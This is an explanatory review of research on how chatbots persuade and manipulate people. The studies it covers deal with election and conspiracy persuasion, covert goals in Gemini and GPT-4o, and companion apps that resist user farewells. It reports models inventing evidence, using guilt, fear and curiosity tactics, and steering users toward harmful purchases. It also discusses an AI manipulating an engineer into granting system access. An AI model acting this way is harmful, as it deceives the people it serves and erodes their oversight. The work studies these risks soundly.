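More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, but a co-author gives the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The 3.9-point shift is about four times what earlier researchers had measured for traditional political advertisements. Those advertisements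 do very little, though, and Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

Chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. None of the published accounts explains why Americans were so much harder to move, but a smaller trial in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, offers a clue. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect there also reached double digits. Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before, while few people have a settled view on psychedelics.

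These trials also support the claim-density account. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, even though all of them were told to stick to the facts. Politically balanced panels of laypeople confirmed the difference. Vargiu and Nai take this as a sign that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what the models know.

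The chatbots shifted people by a few points on a scale, which seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Rand says about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These figures come from survey answers, and no one observed how the participants actually voted.

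### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Chatbots can raise people's belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they can lower it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT‑4o from which researchers had removed nearly all safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference within the margin of error. The study had no control group because earlier trials had found almost no change in belief after unrelated chats.

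The ordinary GPT‑4o, with its safeguards in place, argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively. One participant initially gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT‑4o presented invented evidence, that estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT‑4o corrected the false claims.

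That participant was an extreme case, but corrections worked on average too, leaving people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. However, the correction came straight after the deception and included an admission that the chatbot had misled them. Outside an experiment, people may hear a rebuttal weeks later from someone they don't trust, or they may never hear one.

The case against a conspiracy theory had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while the case for the theory moved only 7% that far. It also had much more influence on what people would say in public. In one trial, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points among people who heard the case against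 it, and rose by at most nine points, which could be chance, among those who heard the case for it. This may be because people are more careful about the truth when their reputation is at stake.

However, participants liked the misleading chatbot better. They thought its arguments were stronger and its information newer, and they ended up trusting AI more than people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found half-plausible, so arguing against one also challenged their judgement.

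A simple safeguard made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT‑4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theory still lowered belief by 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

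But 4.6 points is still an effect. A chatbot can support a false conclusion with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as in the invented case earlier. Checking whether each sentence is true won't catch this. Across all the trials with GPT‑4o, promoting a conspiracy still persuaded people in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

Costello and colleagues also compared four leading models, giving each permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT‑5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether a chatbot will mislead people on request therefore depends a great deal on how its developer trained it.

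A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to older conspiracy theories, but new ones have no such record. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports trials run within days of the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A debunking chat increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death but had no detectable effect on trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump. The researchers suggest that the attempt may not yet have had a clear official explanation, which would have left the chatbot with little to offer.

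These chats seem to persuade through their content rather than the authority of a machine. Waldron describes a further trial in which chatbot arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics, people who had reason to think it was politically biased were harder to convince.

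### Tailoring arguments to the person

A chatbot that knows someone's age, party and personality could pick the arguments most likely to persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out that this tailoring only helps if different groups respond differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute. Salvi and colleagues think most of the evidence favours tailoring, and that language models remove its main practical obstacle, the work of profiling people and writing for each of them.

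Experiments conflict on whether tailoring a political message to its reader makes it more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements matched to the reader's personality worked better than unmatched ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT‑4 wrote using the reader's personal data had no detectable advantage over generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better.

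Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. In the 2025 trials with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. One gave the chatbot the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and the other two also used details such as age, gender and party in training. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. An experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss an effect that small, so the studies that found nothing and the one that found a slight benefit may well reflect the same small effect.

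The result on personality-matched advertisements is harder to reconcile with these findings. But an advertisement can't react to its reader, whereas a chatbot learns what someone thinks during the conversation, so a profile may add little. The 2025 trials found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but the 2025 trials were larger and deserve more weight on this point.

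All these experiments tailored arguments to a stranger's survey answers. A companion chatbot may have months of conversations in which a user confided their fears and talked about their family, and the experiments didn't measure how much more persuasive that would make it.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect wears off. Between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month in the 2025 trials, and about a third in the trials with American voters. The longest follow-up is the September 2026 one already mentioned, which covered 2,782 participants in the first three experiments against human persuaders. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

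The AI's lead over humans had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated. Hackenburg and colleagues registered plans for the main experiments in advance but not for the follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution.

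Even a small lasting effect is evidence against the common suspicion that participants simply give the answer they think the researchers want, since few people would remember to do that ten months later. The follow-up is also some evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people with text. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect held up at least as well as the humans' did.

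### Whether it matters outside experiments

The sceptics mostly accept these results but doubt that they matter for elections. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that a message has to reach voters before it can persuade them. Experiments skip this step by paying people for their attention, which real campaigns spend much of their money trying to get.

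Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with what campaigns already do. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment, with a newer model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, found no advantage for the chatbot either. Claiming to be human made no difference to the chatbot's effect.

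Chen and colleagues then estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional methods. But a campaign can buy as much television time as it can afford, while nobody has found a dependable way to get millions of voters to chat with a political bot. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but expected the risk to grow.

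Their comparison probably underestimates chatbots. They based their chatbot's instructions on research into sympathetic canvassing and told it to build rapport and acknowledge emotions, which resembles the approach that did worse than a bare instruction in the 2025 trials. The chatbot also wrote only about 260 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the AI systems that competed against the debaters wrote in a single reply. A chatbot that supplied more facts might well have beaten the advertisements, at least among people willing to read that much.

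Getting people to keep reading is the harder problem. The people in these trials had volunteered for online surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their 14-minute chats would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They reply that the AI's advantage held in almost every subgroup they examined, that campaigns already send voters billions of texts, and that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. This shows that a chatbot could persuade many kinds of people, but not that those people would keep reading. Vargiu and Nai observe that voters can also ignore a chatbot they don't trust, and that they hear from the other side as well.

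Companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble reaching an audience, because people already use these systems every week without being paid, sometimes to talk about politics. A company that wanted to favour one side could do so in conversations that users had started themselves. None of these trials suggests that any company has done this.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Imagine a campaign in an electorate of one million, a month before the vote. Every input below is an assumption:

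- **Reach:** 2% of voters hold a full conversation with the campaign's chatbot.
- **Immediate effect:** 4% of those voters switch to its candidate, which is close to Rand's one in 25.
- **Persistence:** a third of the switchers stick with it until election day, as if votes faded at the same rate as attitudes.

The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 × ⅓, or about 267 votes. If they all come from a single opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice that number, 534, which would matter only in a very close race. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

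| Assumptions | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| As above | 267 |
| Immediate effect of 10% instead of 4% | 667 |
| Persistence of 14% instead of a third | 112 |
| Reach of 50% instead of 2% | 6,667 |

A better chatbot might double or triple the result, but a larger audience could multiply it by 25. The calculation leaves out the opponent, who may also have a chatbot, and assumes each voter has only one conversation. Someone who talks with the same chatbot every day could hear the argument again before the first effect had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues want future trials to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

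## Hidden aims and manipulative tactics in conversation

The voters in the candidate trials knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. But someone who asks a chatbot which fund to invest in, or how to deal with a critical boss, expects advice and may not suspect that it has a hidden aim. In several experiments, researchers have given chatbots such aims and measured the effects on the people who talked with them.

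### Gemini with a covert goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these tests, on their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people, with 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each person did one task, on public policy, finance or health. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again.

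The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as turning the person against a policy or towards a riskier fund. For one of these groups, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, they named no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group turned over cards with prewritten arguments, which also favoured one side.

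The policy task covered national questions such as high-speed rail in Britain or replacing farm subsidies with cash payments in India. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and give part of a £3 bonus, or a similar sum in local currency, to a campaign group. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small extra bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they chose between a more effective supplement and a less risky one for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

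### Counting the tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics, which they had chosen with the help of outside experts:

- **Appeals to guilt:** making people feel that they have acted badly or would do so by not acting.
- **Appeals to fear:** exaggerating a real danger or inventing one.
- **Othering and maligning:** attributing bad qualities to an outside group or blaming it unfairly.
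- **Doubt in the environment:** weakening people's trust in those around them or in institutions such as the news media.
- **Doubt in perception:** making people question their own memory, abilities or point of view.
- **False promises:** offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- **Social conformity pressure:** pushing people to fit in with a group.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** pretending that time or supply is short.

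A second language model, acting as a judge, read all of Gemini's replies in the policy task and marked the tactics it found. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases.

The humans had trouble with the borderline cases too. When experts labelled a small sample of them, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more consistent than laypeople. But 0.15 is still very weak agreement, so the exact rates of manipulation are uncertain. Comparisons between the two versions of Gemini are more reliable because the same judge scored both.

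The judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. The lower figure is arguably more troubling, because a company that only told its chatbot to promote a certain fund would be giving it a similar instruction, and Gemini had also been told not to deceive in that case.

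The human trial had no version of Gemini without a goal, so it can't show how often these tactics turn up in ordinary advice. The researchers tested such a version with simulated users, asking it only to help them decide. The judge found tactics in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% when Gemini had a covert goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. Gemini used more tactics with simulated users than with real people, but a goal alone seems to make them much more common.

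### Effects on beliefs and behaviour

The table shows the share of people in each group who ended up doing what the chatbot or cards favoured, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who initially opposed the goal and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened view" covers people who were initially neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

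| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
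| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did. It had less effect on behaviour. More people signed petitions and staked their bonus after talking with it, but the differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. People were no more likely to ask for a professional adviser in the finance or health tasks.

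In the health task, Gemini strengthened fewer people's views when given only a goal than the cards did, though the difference was barely statistically significant. One possible reason is that the health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views in the finance task. People also rated Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive in the health task than in the other tasks, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

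The cards strengthened the views of 58% of people in the health task but only 17% in the finance task, so Gemini had a much lower baseline to beat in finance. The conversation may also have helped people understand the funds. Gemini's large lead over the cards in finance therefore doesn't prove that people are especially easy to manipulate about money.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the US or the UK, 22 showed a clear difference. Indians were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. But these comparisons combine two groups, people who chatted and people who read cards, and the policies differed from country to country. The comparisons show that a result from one country may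 not hold in another, but they can't show which population is most susceptible to AI.

### Why more tactics did not mean more success

Instructions to manipulate people more than tripled Gemini's use of manipulative tactics in the policy task but made almost no difference to what people believed or did. In finance, the instructions clearly increased Gemini's influence on only one of the four measures. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much a chatbot will influence people.

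The tactics may still work. In the health task, Gemini changed 55% of opponents' minds when instructed to manipulate and 41% when given only its goal. The judge scored only the policy conversations, so nobody knows how often Gemini used each tactic in the health task. The goal-only version also banned deception, which may explain part of the gap.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so if it had cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or maligned a group. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the tactics may not have caused the differences. Gemini may, for example, have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

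### Advice with a hidden incentive

The control group in the Gemini trial read cards, so the trial's results combine the effect of a hidden goal with the effect of having a conversation. To separate the two, a trial needs a chatbot that gives advice without a hidden goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included one in a randomised trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*.

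Each participant played someone seeking advice in three invented situations. Some were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others faced low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a likely scam, a product over budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, chatted with GPT‑4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

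The neutral version of GPT‑4o tried to help. A second version had a hidden objective to earn points, with 100 for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of 11 manipulative tactics.

| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
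| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices, which agrees with the policy results for Gemini. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But the version without the list also had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. So the result shows that GPT‑4o can manipulate people without a list of tactics, but it doesn't show that a hidden objective alone is enough.

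When GPT‑4o did have the list, it mostly picked pleasant tactics. In conversations about emotional problems, it tried to associate the harmful option with good feelings in 46% of its replies and to make the user feel guilty in only 5%. That may help explain why most people didn't object. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked with a manipulative version called it helpful. In comments on their overall impressions, 13% to 29% of the shoppers and 8% to 10% of those with emotional problems mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

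There is reason for some caution about the size of these effects. The abstract puts harmful shifts for purchases at 62.3% with a hidden objective and 35.8% with the neutral chatbot, a smaller gap than in the detailed results. The figures also count people who switched from one harmful option to another. Participants were choosing between unbranded products for an imaginary customer, so they had little reason to resist the chatbot's influence.

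Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used questions closer to people's own lives and found smaller effects. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT‑4o for five to ten turns. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

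Some versions of GPT‑4o had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, encouraging overwork, collecting personal details or promoting a sponsored product. Others had a benign one, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline or mentioning cheaper alternatives. A third set had no hidden incentive. Some versions in each set also had a profile of the user.

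Harmful incentives moved beliefs about ten points in the intended direction, while benign ones had no detectable effect. Having a profile made no clear difference, which agrees with most research on tailored political arguments. Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.83 points across all versions with an incentive, compared with 1.44 without one. Their figures for the separate groups imply an average closer to four, so the ten-point result for harmful incentives is more useful.

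Many people probably already agreed that they should rest or seek support from friends, so a benign chatbot had little room to change their minds. Harmful advice therefore may not be inherently more persuasive. A fairer test would use statements on which people started equally far from the chatbot's position.

Shen and colleagues also found that existing methods for detecting manipulative language were poor at identifying the conversations that changed people's beliefs. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly from the transcript. The best model, GPT‑4o, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes and so accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

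### When every statement is true

Like the truthful arguments for conspiracy theories, advice can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose Elena has £60 to spend on a fitness tracker that records her steps and sleep. Tracker A costs £55, with no further charges. Tracker B costs £35, but its sleep function costs £4 a month after the first three months. The company behind the chatbot earns a commission on B.

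Elena asks which one to buy. The chatbot recommends B and says it costs £20 less and has a longer battery life. She asks whether it records sleep, and the chatbot says it does, in more detail than A. When she asks about drawbacks, it says some owners find the strap stiff. Every statement is true, but by the ninth month B has cost her more than A would have, and after two years she has spent £119 instead of £55.

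Elena was misled because she drew a reasonable conclusion from what the chatbot left out. Suppose she knows that half of all cheap trackers have a fee like this, and that a neutral adviser would mention the fee nine times out of ten. If a neutral adviser says nothing about a fee, the chance that there is one falls from 50% to about 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

But an adviser who wants to sell B would never mention the fee, so she learns nothing from its silence and the chance is still 50%. Her reasoning is sound, but it rests on a false belief about who is advising her. If she had known about the commission, she could have asked about running costs or looked elsewhere. Sabour and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements, which people treat with some scepticism because they know someone is trying to sell them something.

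A user could discover what the chatbot left out by asking the same question of another chatbot with no stake in the sale.

No experiment has measured how much harm a strictly truthful chatbot with a hidden aim can do. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, GPT‑4o was free to invent evidence and occasionally did. The goal-only version of Gemini was instructed not to deceive, but the judge still found manipulative tactics in some of its replies. The closest evidence is that GPT‑4o had a small effect when it promoted conspiracy theories using only truthful arguments.

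### How hard it is to manipulate a chosen person

Research ethics kept the stakes low in all these experiments. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products, and they allowed Gemini to be more aggressive with simulated users than with real ones. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom might have been especially vulnerable. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and crime.

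These precautions could make the results too low or too high. A chatbot might do more harm to a person in crisis than to a healthy volunteer. But people may take bad advice about imaginary money that they would question if the money were their own.

The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the most serious fear, that an AI system could talk a particular person into doing something grave, such as convincing an engineer to give it access to a protected computer system. There is good reason to think this is still hard to do reliably, since even well-known techniques for getting people to comply have modest effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request first makes them only slightly more likely to agree to a large one, and in nearly half of the studies it made no difference or backfired.

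The chatbot experiments also show how unpredictable individuals are. In the trial by Shen and colleagues, changes in belief varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 22 points even without a hidden incentive. This was twice the average effect of a harmful incentive. Someone trying to manipulate a particular engineer would have little idea whether she would move by 30 points, stay put or become more suspicious. She would also have time to think and colleagues to consult, and the consequences of the act would be far more serious for her than losing part of a £3 bonus.

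Still, people can be led into serious acts under the right conditions. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. In another version, two other apparent participants refused to go on, and only 10% of participants continued to the end. A chatbot lacks the authority of a scientist in the room, but a person who confides only in a chatbot may have nobody nearby to object. None of the three trials tested companionship or followed people over months of use.

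An attacker may also not need to manipulate any particular person. A tactic that succeeds only 1% of the time will probably fail on one chosen engineer. But if the attacker can try it on 200 engineers, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because an engineer who notices one can warn the others.

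## Emotional attachment to chatbots as a means of influence

Someone with a companion chatbot may have talked with it every evening for a year, whereas the volunteers in the experiments on hidden aims had started using theirs only minutes before it began to steer them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than apps designed for companionship.

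Attachment could help a chatbot keep a person talking, sell them something or change their beliefs. Researchers have run experiments on prolonging conversations and changing beliefs, but most of the evidence about getting money from people comes from crime.

### How attachment forms

Psychologists use "attachment" for a tie to someone who provides comfort and safety, and whom people seek out when they are upset. Losing the tie hurts. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews studies in which distressed people without human company formed such ties to chatbots whose replies seemed supportive. The ties deepened through self-disclosure, as human ones do. For example, a user might mention a quarrel with her sister, receive a sympathetic reply, and tell the chatbot something more private the next evening. The chatbot also answers when her friends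 are asleep, and it may ask about her sister a week later.

Users can become strongly attached to chatbots. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, and users complained that their companions had become "cold" and "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, shut down months later, users organised digital funerals. These accounts come from the people who cared most, so they don't show how common such strong attachment is.

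Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth to test what causes attachment. They took Llama‑3.1‑70B, an openly available model, and trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations towards a chosen trait. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers made five versions this way, and each participant talked with one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and gave the model access to earlier chats for only some participants.

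On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones, and felt about ten points better understood. Attachment peaked at half the maximum dose of warmth, perhaps because people dislike a machine that gushes or claims to have lived a life. The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones tended to be warmer. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway to the dose that produced the most attachment.

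Talking about emotional topics rather than politics raised people's reliance on the chatbot by nearly nine points and their comfort with confiding in it by nearly seven. People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this made no difference to most outcomes. Warmth may create an illusion of memory, since people without the memory feature thought a warm chatbot's replies were more personalised than a cold one's. Remembered details may also matter more after a year than after four weeks of short chats.

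### Keeping a user talking

When a user says goodbye, a companion app has a chance to keep her in the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations. They then tested how six popular companion apps replied to farewells. GPT‑4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

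Five of the apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of farewells. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some apps actively exploit farewells, but the audit doesn't quite show that anyone planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked with popular characters, some of which may have been playing possessive roles. A language model can also learn clinging goodbyes from romantic fiction, even if no one at the company wants them. Still, Flourish's record suggests that companies can avoid such replies, though those that earn money from advertisements or subscriptions have little financial reason to.

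To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they were using, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

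| Reply to a farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt by the user's leaving | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 43 |
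| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's abstract reports that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure seems to refer to the number of messages. The time people spent rose about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half.

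People spent much of the extra time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they were going. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". The most effective tactic was an appeal to curiosity, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing but didn't say what it was. Statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or, with the more forceful tactics, anger, rather than enjoyment.

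The tactics worked without attachment. The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and in another experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked just as well after five. Guilt didn't explain the effect of any tactic, although several messages seem designed to cause it. So the experiments show that a chatbot can delay a stranger's departure by exploiting curiosity and good manners. A user who has confided in her companion for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving, or she might have learned to ignore its pleas.

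The forceful tactics, in which the chatbot acted hurt or wouldn't let the user go, made people who read them far more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint that the chatbot had more to say did not have this effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Intentions about an imaginary app may not match what people do with a real one. Still, a company that tested different goodbyes and kept the one with the longest stays and fewest complaints would probably choose the hint.

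Bringing someone back to a chatbot every day matters more than keeping her there for another minute. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first chat, but only about four points more after the twentieth. Yet people who had talked with a warm version were almost six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as wanting no longer matching liking, which also happens in addiction, though usually in a far more severe form. About 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one more fitted this pattern.

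"Dependency" may be too strong a word for that pattern. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad about the end of something they don't need. Participants could also choose to say goodbye at the end of the study, which took extra time. About 44% did, but the share was about the same for warm and cold versions overall.

### Loneliness and dependence over a month

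The month-long trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured loneliness and time spent with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

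On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but also a little less dependent on the chatbot. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded with heavier use.

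Heavy use was still linked to more loneliness, more dependence and less socialising after the researchers adjusted for where each participant started on these measures. That adjustment can't rule out the effect of changes during the month, such as a break-up that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk with ChatGPT. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

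There is a serious case that AI companions help lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking with a companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one of those studies, people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Fang and colleagues also cite evidence that chatbots may have helped prevent suicides. For someone who is housebound or recently widowed, an hour of feeling heard is worth having even if it has no lasting effect. People also depend on friends, and that dependence is not usually considered harmful in itself.

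The longer trial by Kirk and colleagues found little lasting benefit. People felt better right after talking with a warm version than with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). Those who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

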